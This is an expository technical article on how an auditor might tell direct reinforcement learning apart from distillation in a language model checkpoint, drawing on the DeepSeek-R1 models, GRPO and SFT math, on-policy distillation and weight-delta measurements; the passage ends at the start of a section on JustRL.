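# Telling reinforcement learning apart from distillation of reinforcement-learned outputs in a checkpoint

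## Reinforcement learning, distillation and the DeepSeek-R1 models

A large language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training changes. A model can have hundreds of billions of them. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from sources such as web pages and books and becomes a base model. Further training turns the base model into, for example, a chat assistant or a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.

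Developers have two main ways to make a reasoning model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In distillation, a model that already reasons well writes out solutions and a second model trains to reproduce them. The resulting models can look much alike. An auditor who doubts the developer's account, or never received one, would have to work out from the model itself which method the developer used.

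A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. Training runs in stages, and the checkpoint a stage starts from is its source checkpoint. The weight delta is the trained weights minus the source checkpoint's weights. For example, if a weight goes from 0.0312 to 0.0315 during the stage, its delta is 0.0003. An inspector needs both checkpoints to compute the weight delta. If three stages of training lie between them, the delta mixes the effects of all three.

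In distillation, a student model trains on text written by a teacher model. The text consists of traces, which are recorded chains of reasoning or, for models that act through tools, recorded sequences of actions and observations. Only text passes from teacher to student, so the two models can differ in size and design and can come from different companies.

### How reinforcement learning scores an answer

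In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer and gives the reward. The program compares the final answer to a maths problem with a known one, or runs tests on code. Direct RL means applying RL to the model under inspection, using rewards for that model's own outputs.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trains its reasoning models with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO drops the second network and compares answers to the same question with each other:

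1. The model writes a group of *G* answers to one question.
2. The program scores them, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

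If μ is the group's mean reward and *s* is its standard deviation, the advantage of answer *i* is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to 17 × 24 and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
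| 4,080 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token of the first answer gets the same advantage of +1.73, even in clumsy or mistaken steps that did no harm. The other three answers get −0.58 on every token, even in steps that were correct. If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are correct.

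If all four answers are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant to keep the division stable.) Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, point out that a question the model always fails therefore has no influence on the update, and that the easier questions determine the updates. This kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

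Two further parts of GRPO limit how much the model changes. One caps the benefit from changing an answer's probability too much in a single round. The other penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. In its reasoning runs, DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not permanently tie the model to its source checkpoint.

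### How supervised fine-tuning scores an answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict a fixed set of texts token by token. When a teacher model wrote those texts as traces, the procedure is trace distillation. For a question *q* and a teacher's answer *o* with |*o*| tokens, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

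Here $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to the teacher's next token given the question and the teacher's text so far. Training pushes hardest on the tokens the student was unlikely to write, since a token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

GRPO rewards the model for reaching a correct answer, whatever steps it took, while SFT rewards it for reproducing what the teacher wrote. The SFT formula has no term for correctness, so the student learns the teacher's wrong answers as readily as the right ones. Developers therefore usually filter the traces before training.

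The two methods compute similar updates, and *DeepSeekMath* writes both as one expression. Each update is a sum over tokens, where each token contributes the direction in weight space that would make it more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, while in GRPO it is the advantage plus a small correction from the drift penalty. In the worked example, the coefficients would be +1.73 for one answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. The methods differ in who wrote the text and in the coefficient, and developers can vary these independently, as they do in on-policy distillation and in SFT on a model's own correct answers.

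Reinforcement learning and distillation still differ greatly in practice. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, note that a supervised loss always carries information about the correct response, even for a problem the student could never have solved. This is a large part of why distillation is appealing for small models.

### The DeepSeek-R1 family

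DeepSeek described its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the family contains examples of both routes and of mixtures.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case of direct RL. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, using GRPO with no SFT beforehand. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew much longer, but they were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

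Even in this case, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the pre-training data of DeepSeek-V3-Base contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of their habits before any RL began. To check whether RL works without such data, DeepSeek ran it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. RL could evidently produce gains without reasoning traces in the base model's training data.

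DeepSeek-R1 itself alternates between SFT and RL. The AIME 2024 score after each stage is in brackets.

1. SFT of DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand "cold start" traces. R1-Zero wrote the raw versions, and human annotators and another DeepSeek model made them readable (59.0).
2. RL much as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language (74.0).
3. SFT on about 800,000 samples. For about 600,000 of them, the checkpoint from stage 2 wrote several answers to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks (78.1).
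4. A second round of RL, 1,700 steps long, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness (79.8).

According to the appendix on training settings, stage 3 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base again rather than continuing from the stage 2 checkpoint. The resulting checkpoint was therefore a distilled model whose teacher had gone through RL (upstream RL), but it had received no direct RL itself. It scored 78.1 on AIME, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model with RL alone. The finished R1 then received a fairly short course of direct RL, so most of the RL in its history reached it through text generated by the teacher.

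DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to train six smaller students from other developers' models, four from Qwen and two from Meta's Llama series.

| Student | Source checkpoint | Initial learning rate | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 69.7 |
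| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 70.0 |

The learning rate sets how large a step each update takes. DeepSeek trained the students on 804,745 samples, going through the data two or three times. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, and roughly three-quarters were maths or code. DeepSeek used only SFT, with no RL stage, although it expected that RL would have raised the students' scores substantially. The name "R1-Distill" is slightly loose, since the finished R1 did not generate the reasoning traces. The last student in the table started from a model that Meta had already instruction-trained, so "no RL stage" describes only DeepSeek's training, and Meta may have used RL earlier.

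### DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion weights

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well through RL as through distillation. It ran RL on the Qwen2.5-32B base model for more than 10,000 steps, using maths, coding and science problems, and compared the result with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which started from the same checkpoint.

| Benchmark | Direct RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
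| AIME 2024, single answer | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation outperformed RL on every benchmark. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports averages, excluding the majority-vote score, of 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for RL, and treats distillation as the standard way to train the smaller models in a family. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion, but added that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

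The gap is less general than it looks. *DAPO* (2025) describes an RL run on the same Qwen base model that reached 50 on AIME 2024 in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. Plain GRPO reached 30 in that setup, and changes to the algorithm added the other 20 points. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) reports a result that contradicts DeepSeek's. A 24-billion-weight model scored 65.4 on AIME 2024 with distillation alone, 65.8 with RL alone and 70.7 with distillation followed by RL. RL alone scored higher than distillation alone on MATH-500 and GPQA, but lower on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The size of DeepSeek's gap therefore probably depends a good deal on how well each company's RL worked and on the model it started from.

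Kim and colleagues call the comparison "apples-to-oranges" because RL has only the model's own resources to work with, whereas a stronger teacher brings in knowledge the student lacked. They also ran a comparison with a teacher much closer to the student. They applied RL to a small Qwen maths model, which raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then trained the original model by SFT on the RL-trained model's correct answers, and it reached 74.2%. SFT on the original model's own correct answers raised accuracy to just 63.4%, so the improvement came from what RL had done to the teacher's text. This result is awkward for anyone trying to infer a model's history, because two models with the same starting point reached nearly the same accuracy through different training.

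DeepSeek's list of released weights does not include its RL-trained 32B model, so outside researchers can't readily compare that model's weights with those of its distilled 32B counterpart. The RL run also used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while distillation started at 6 × 10⁻⁵, 30 times higher, so a larger change in the distilled weights could reflect the learning rate alone. Researchers elsewhere have compared other models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), for instance, compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero, which another group trained with RL from the same source checkpoint.

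Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model learned to reason. Can an inspector tell from the finished weights, and perhaps the source checkpoint, whether the model itself went through RL or learned from the outputs of an RL-trained teacher?

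## Training methods that lie between reinforcement learning and copying

Whether a model went through RL or learned from a teacher's text is really three questions about its training:

- Who wrote the training text, the model itself or a teacher?
- What scored the text? A program might have checked the final answer, or a teacher might have rated every token. In plain SFT nothing scores the text.
- Did the developer prepare all the text in advance, or did new text replace the old as the model changed?

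Direct RL and trace distillation have different answers to all three. Other methods mix the answers.

| Method | Who writes the text | What scores it | New text as the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RL | The model itself | A reward for each answer | Yes |
| Trace distillation | A teacher | Nothing | No |
| SFT on reward-filtered answers | The model itself or a teacher | A reward decides which answers stay | Sometimes |
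| Offline GRPO | A teacher | A reward, compared with other answers to the same question | No |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A teacher's probability for each token | Yes |

The rows overlap. The R1-Distill models also belong in the row for reward-filtered answers, because DeepSeek filtered the teacher's reasoning traces for correctness before training on them.

*DeepSeekMath* varied some of these choices separately in experiments on a model with 1.3 billion weights. In one run, the model wrote answers before training began and then learned from the correct ones by SFT. In another, the latest version of the model kept writing new answers, and training again used only the correct ones. The two runs did about equally well at first, but the second did clearly better later, when the model had moved further from the version that wrote the old answers. GRPO, which also used new answers,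 did better still.

### SFT on a model's own correct answers

Suppose a program gives an answer *o* to question *q* a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let *C* be the set of correct answers and *p* the probability that the model writes one of them. The simplest form of RL tries to raise *p*. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the direction that raises *p* fastest is:

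$$\nabla p = \sum_{o \in C} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \,\right]$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient. The model writes many answers, and training multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward and averages the results. Wrong answers have a reward of zero, so they contribute nothing.

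Now suppose the developer throws away the wrong answers and applies SFT to the rest. Each correct answer turns up among the survivors with its original probability divided by *p*, so the expected gradient is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \mid o \in C \,\right] = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{o \in C} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

For a single question, one step of SFT on the model's own correct answers has the same expected direction as one step of RL and differs only in length. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives this derivation and extends it to GRPO, which in an idealized form multiplies the plain RL gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

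| Chance of a correct answer | Plain RL | SFT on correct answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 3.33 |

When a batch contains several questions, these multipliers change how much each question contributes to the total. If the developer gives every question equal weight, SFT on correct answers favors hard questions. If the developer instead samples the same number of attempts at each question and pools all the correct ones, hard questions supply fewer correct answers and the factor of 1/*p* cancels. The pooled version then matches plain RL up to a single constant factor, as long as neither method divides by the length of the answer.

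GRPO penalizes wrong answers by subtracting a constant from every reward, while SFT never directly lowers an answer's probability. The subtraction makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't change its expected value, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over a model's own answers is zero. This holds only when the model being trained wrote the answers, so the subtraction can change the expected gradient in offline GRPO.

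The equivalence also holds for only one step. After that, the answers come from an older version of the model, unless the model generates new ones. This may partly explain why SFT on a model's own correct answers gained so much less than RL in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Reward-filtered SFT is older than today's reasoning models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write reasoning for many questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. They describe the method as an approximation to a policy gradient. It is inexact because the model wrote its most likely answer instead of sampling at random, and training took several steps on each batch. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained on that reasoning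 with the hint removed, so the model could learn even from questions it had never solved.

*STaR* restarted training from the original pre-trained model in every round. The final weight delta therefore came from a single SFT run, even though many rounds of reward filtering had shaped the training text. DeepSeek-R1's third stage also restarted from the base model, so comparing the base weights with the weights after that stage would also show an SFT update.

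Filtering also works on text that the model being trained did not write. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes SFT on filtered answers as a reward-weighted objective that holds whether that model or another one wrote them. With a teacher's answers, however, the gradient is no longer the policy gradient derived above, because the average is over answers the teacher tends to write, which the student might almost never write.

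If a model repeatedly writes new answers and is trained on the correct ones, the procedure is RL with a 0/1 reward, except that it may weight questions differently. Its developer could still accurately call it supervised fine-tuning, so an inspector could struggle even to say what counts as direct RL.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes an implementation by that AI company:

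1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's.
4. The program passes the differences to ordinary RL code as advantages.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. The company notes that RL code with a drift penalty needs only a one-line change, which replaces the reference copy of the model with the teacher.

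The procedure follows from the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For the next token *v* after a given stretch of text, with student probabilities $\pi_\theta$ and teacher probabilities $\pi_T$, it is:

$$D = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \left[ \log \pi_\theta(v) - \log \pi_T(v) \right]$$

Differentiating the product gives two terms:

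$$\nabla D = \sum_v \nabla \pi_\theta(v) \left[ \log \pi_\theta(v) - \log \pi_T(v) \right] + \sum_v \nabla \pi_\theta(v)$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the last sum is zero. Replacing $\nabla \pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ and reversing the sign gives the direction that reduces the divergence:

$$-\nabla D = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \left( \log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_\theta(v) \right) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v) \right]$$

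This is a policy gradient whose advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *OPD+* that the term that vanishes for reverse KL does not vanish for other divergences, so treating those divergences as fixed rewards gives the wrong gradient. When they did this with forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, accuracy on a tool-use test fell to zero. With the correct gradient, accuracy rose from 25% before distillation to 59%.

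On-policy distillation can use forward KL instead of reverse KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, treated the direction of KL and the source of the text (student or teacher) as independent choices and covered all four combinations. Forward KL on the student's text is closer to supervised learning, since the student copies the teacher's next-token probabilities, but the text preceding each token is the student's own.

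The policy gradient also accounts only for the next token. An early token affects everything the student writes afterwards, but Thinking Machines ignores this effect because including it did not improve performance. Piskorz and colleagues likewise treat the student's text as fixed during each update, and note that the result is generally not the full gradient of the divergence between whole answers.

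None of this involves checking whether an answer is right. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher most heavily penalizes the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from what came before. GRPO would have penalized every token equally, provided another attempt in the group was correct.

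A teacher's probabilities can nevertheless carry a reward. Suppose the teacher started from the same base model $\pi_0$ as the student and went through RL with a drift penalty of strength β. The ideal result of that RL is:

$$\pi_T(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_0(o \mid q)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z(q)}$$

Here *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before its first update, the student is identical to the base model, so the log-probability gap between teacher and student over a whole answer is $r(o)/\beta - \log Z(q)$. The $\log Z(q)$ term is the same for every answer to the question, so it drops out of the expected gradient and leaves the RL gradient divided by β. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also derives this result. The student's first step would then match a step of direct RL even though no program checked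 its answers. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) extends the connection past the first step by rewriting on-policy distillation as RL with a drift penalty, where the reward is the log-probability gap between the teacher and a reference model.

Real teachers fall short of this ideal. Many come from a different base model, so the gap also includes the teacher's knowledge and habits. The teacher and student can also be the same model. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model is given a reference solution when it acts as the teacher but not when it writes as the student.

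Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team in which on-policy distillation raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours, while RL from the same starting point reached 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours. This gives developers a practical reason to use on-policy distillation, so an inspector is likely to encounter models that learned from their own text but received no reward for correct answers.

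### Offline GRPO and the comparison of six losses

Offline GRPO compares answers with each other as GRPO does, but it uses answers that a teacher wrote in advance. In KRAFTON AI's *Continual Post-Training of LLMs via Offline GRPO for Mathematical Reasoning*, the teacher was the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the majority. In ordinary GRPO, a group of answers that are all correct has no effect, which does little harm because the model can already solve the problem. A teacher's perfect score doesn't mean that the student can solve it, so KRAFTON AI added 0.1 to the advantages in those groups. On the two halves of AIME 2025, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 and 63.9, compared with 55.8 and 57.4 for SFT.

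Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, tested how much such differences in scoring affect the weights. A DeepSeek model wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 maths problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on this data with six losses and compared the weight deltas by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two deltas point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles.

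| Loss | What it does with the teacher's answers | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Copies all of them | 1 |
| RFT | Copies only the correct ones | 0.977 |
| RIFT | Weights each answer according to its reward | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Scores each answer against others in its group | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by the student's own probability for it | 0.572 |
| DPO | Favors the correct answer in pairs of right and wrong ones | about 0.06 |

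Dropping the wrong answers hardly changed the direction of the update. This may be partly because there were few to drop, since the data produced only about 1,800 pairs for DPO, compared with about 75,000 answers for the other losses.

Offline GRPO moved further from SFT than RFT did, with 67% of its delta at right angles to the SFT delta. By Pythagoras's theorem, it still had 74% of its length along the SFT direction. The same formula puts the RFT delta at about 21% orthogonal. One reason for the larger shift is that the effect of subtracting the group average no longer cancels out when the model being trained did not write the answers. This experiment added 0.1 to every advantage, so if three of four answers were correct, each correct answer got a coefficient of 0.35 and the wrong one got −0.65. If all four were correct, each got only 0.1. Problems on which the teacher sometimes failed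 therefore had far more influence relative to other problems than they do in SFT, where every coefficient is 1.

DFT, which comes from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), uses no information about correctness, yet its delta was further from SFT's than offline GRPO's was. An inspector who treated distance from the SFT direction as evidence of RL would therefore judge DFT to be more like RL than offline GRPO, which does use rewards.

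Nikolich and colleagues also ran ordinary online GRPO, in which the student wrote its own answers. The resulting delta had a cosine of 0.025 with the SFT delta and was 99.8% orthogonal to it. Switching to the student's own text seems to have changed the delta's direction much more than adding a reward to the teacher's text did.

But that run also lasted only 600 steps with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, while the offline comparison used checkpoints from step 1,000 and, except for DPO, a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. In a separate test, a tenfold change in learning rate lowered the cosine between two SFT runs to about 0.55. Online GRPO also barely changed the model's performance, which went from 94.0% to 93.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from five to six of 30 AIME 2026 problems solved. An update with so little visible effect could be mostly noise, which would be nearly orthogonal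 to almost any other update. A second online run, using the DAPO version of the algorithm, had a cosine of −0.16 with the first, so the two RL runs did not share a direction either.

All the training used adapters, small matrices added to a model's original weights, which stay fixed. The adapters covered only the attention weights, which control how the model draws on earlier tokens, and the training problems were all maths. The offline pattern did reappear in a 3-billion-weight Llama model. The random seed is a more serious problem. The comparisons between losses shared one seed, and when Nikolich and colleagues trained with the same loss under two seeds, the cosine between the two deltas was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. They traced this to the adapters' random starting values and found that the two solutions behaved much alike. Two nearly orthogonal deltas might therefore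 come from the same method run with different seeds.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, point out that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence without a baseline for chance. They also report a controlled pair of SFT and RL runs whose weight changes were nearly identical in direction and size. They conclude that knowing which algorithm was used is not enough to predict the geometry of the weight changes.

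### What a test could look for

A test for the training method could look for signs of the reward or of the source of the training text. Signs of the reward seem harder to detect. Training on only a teacher's correct answers produced almost the same update as training on all of them, and for a model's own answers, RL with a 0/1 reward is the same procedure in expectation as SFT on the correct ones.

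The source of the text looks more promising, but the evidence is mixed. When Piskorz and colleagues changed the source and kept the other settings fixed, the share of weights that changed depended much more on the learning rate than on the source. The large shift in the Qwen3-4B experiment may therefore be partly due to its other settings.

Even a reliable test for whether a model was trained on text it wrote would not identify direct RL, because a model trained by on-policy distillation would pass too. The inspector would also need to know whether the training signal came from a reward or from a teacher. A test for the teacher's influence could help, but it would not distinguish on-policy distillation from trace distillation, and it would also flag a model that had learned from a teacher's traces before going through RL.

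## How the weight changes differ

An inspector who has both a finished checkpoint and its source checkpoint can study the weight delta between them. In most published comparisons, RL produces a smaller delta than SFT and changes fewer weights. But on-policy distillation produces a delta much like RL's, and at least one model trained by direct RL has a delta more like SFT's.

### Measuring a weight change

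Let *W* be the source weights and Δ the weight delta. The relative update norm is the length of the delta divided by the length of the source weights, where length means the square root of the sum of squares:

$$r = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|W\|}$$

Update sparsity is the share of weights that are the same before and after training, within a stated tolerance. Researchers usually compare the two checkpoints in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers release most models, and often count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

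Stable rank describes how many directions the delta spreads over. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. The strength of a piece is called a singular value. If the delta's singular values are $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ in descending order, its stable rank is:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

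This equals 1 when a single piece makes up the whole delta, and it rises as the strength spreads over more pieces.

Singular-value drift compares the singular values of the source matrix, written σ(*W*), with those of the trained matrix:

$$d = \frac{\|\sigma(W + \Delta) - \sigma(W)\|}{\|\sigma(W)\|}$$

As an example, take a source matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its singular values are 4 and 3. Here are three deltas that training might add to it:

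| First row of Δ | Second row of Δ | Relative update norm | Update sparsity | Stable rank | Singular-value drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0 | 0, 0.04 | 1% | 50% | 1.56 | 1% |
| 0, 0.03 | 0.04, 0 | 1% | 50% | 1.56 | 0.03% |
| 0.025, 0.025 | 0.025, 0.025 | 1% | 0% | 1 | 0.71% |

The delta at the top has length √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, which is 1% of 5. Two of the four weights don't change. The delta's singular values are 0.04 and 0.03, so its stable rank is (0.0016 + 0.0009) / 0.0016 = 1.56.

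All three deltas have the same length. The bottom one changes every weight but has rank one, so a delta can be dense and still have the lowest possible stable rank. The other two contain the same numbers, but moving them off the diagonal removes nearly all the drift. The off-diagonal delta mostly rotates the directions that the matrix acts on, with little change to their strengths.

Another measure is based on where the changes fall. Yu and colleagues rebuild each source matrix from the strongest 10% of its components. The principal coordinates are the 10% of positions with the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix. They then calculate the share of changed weights at these positions, which would be about 10% if the changes were placed at random. They do the same for the 10% of source weights closest to zero.

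### The DeepScaleR comparison

Yu and colleagues provide a fairly well-matched test. It involves three models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled students:

- DeepScaleR is a public model that another group trained with GRPO on maths problems.
- For the SFT model, the researchers had DeepScaleR write one answer to each of about 17,000 maths problems and trained a fresh copy of the source checkpoint on those answers.
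- For on-policy distillation, another copy learned from DeepScaleR on the same set of problems.

DeepScaleR's delta therefore comes from direct RL, and the SFT model's comes from trace distillation. All three models inherit upstream RL from the source checkpoint, but the deltas include only later weight changes. The last row of the table shows the delta from DeepSeek's original distillation, measured against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

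| Training | Relative update norm | Update sparsity | Stable rank | Changes on principal coordinates | Changes on near-zero weights | Singular-value drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 0.0725% | 77.9% | 16.1 | 5.3% | 29.7% | 0.0020% |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.828% | 26.6% | 46.5 | 8.8% | 11.8% | 0.0178% |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.0488% | 83.0% | 9.2 | 5.0% | 36.7% | 0.0014% |
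| Original R1 distillation | 11.9% | 3.1% | 82.8 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 2.96% |

The norm and sparsity figures cover all the weights together, while the others are medians over the model's matrices.

The SFT delta is 11 times as long as the RL delta and changes 73% of the weights, compared with 22% for RL. RL changes principal coordinates about half as often as chance would predict and near-zero weights three times as often. SFT is much closer to chance on both measures. An inspector who knew that one of these two checkpoints came from RL and the other from SFT could easily tell which was which.

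On-policy distillation resembles RL in every comparison, and its delta is even smaller and sparser than DeepScaleR's. RL also changed 67.5% of the weights that on-policy distillation changed, compared with 22.1% expected by chance. The student received no reward for correct answers, so a small, sparse delta suggests at most that the model learned from its own text, not that it was trained with a reward.

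Much of the difference in size between the SFT and on-policy distillation weight changes could come from the training settings, because SFT went through the data three times instead of once, at a learning rate ten times higher. The two runs shared a source checkpoint, a teacher and a set of problems, and they reached similar accuracy. On AIME 2024, the source checkpoint scored 29.2%, the SFT model 38.3% and the on-policy model 39.4%. The gap in sparsity remained when only exactly equal weights were counted as unchanged.

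The comparison between RL and SFT is less controlled, because DeepScaleR was trained on its own set of problems with its own settings. The two SFT deltas in the table also differ in length by a factor of 14, more than the factor of 11 between SFT and RL. The original distillation started from a model that had not yet learned to write long reasoning, and it used far more text. An inspector who did not know how much training took place could not say how long an SFT delta should be.

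### Keeping only the strongest directions

The deltas' stable ranks are low for the matrices' size, but none of the deltas is confined to a few directions. A typical delta has a full set of nonzero singular values, most of them small. Yu and colleagues tested whether the strongest directions carry what the model learned. For each of 196 weight matrices, they kept the top 1% of the delta's singular directions (16 in most matrices), rescaled the result to the delta's original norm, and added it to the source checkpoint.

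| Training | Benchmark | Source checkpoint | Full delta | Top 1% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| On-policy distillation | AIME 2025 | 24.4 | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| SFT | AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 38.3 | 1.7 |
| SFT | AIME 2025 | 24.4 | 29.0 | 1.5 |

The top 1% was enough to reproduce the gains from on-policy distillation, but the same procedure with SFT nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems.

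The stretching may be responsible for part of this difference. In a typical matrix, the 16 strongest pieces hold about 15% of the SFT delta's squared length and 29% of the on-policy delta's. Restoring the original length therefore multiplies those pieces by roughly 2.6 for SFT and 1.9 for on-policy distillation, and the SFT delta was already 17 times as long as the on-policy delta. The SFT model also fell far below the source checkpoint, so the altered delta must have done damage, not just left out something useful. Repeating the test without the stretching would show more clearly whether SFT's gains depend on the weaker directions.

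The researchers did not apply the procedure to DeepScaleR, so the result does not establish that a model trained by direct RL would pass.

### JustRL, a counterexample

JustRL is another public model, trained with GRPO from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Yu and colleagues used it as a teacher in the same way, training one student by SFT on its answers and another by on-policy distillation.

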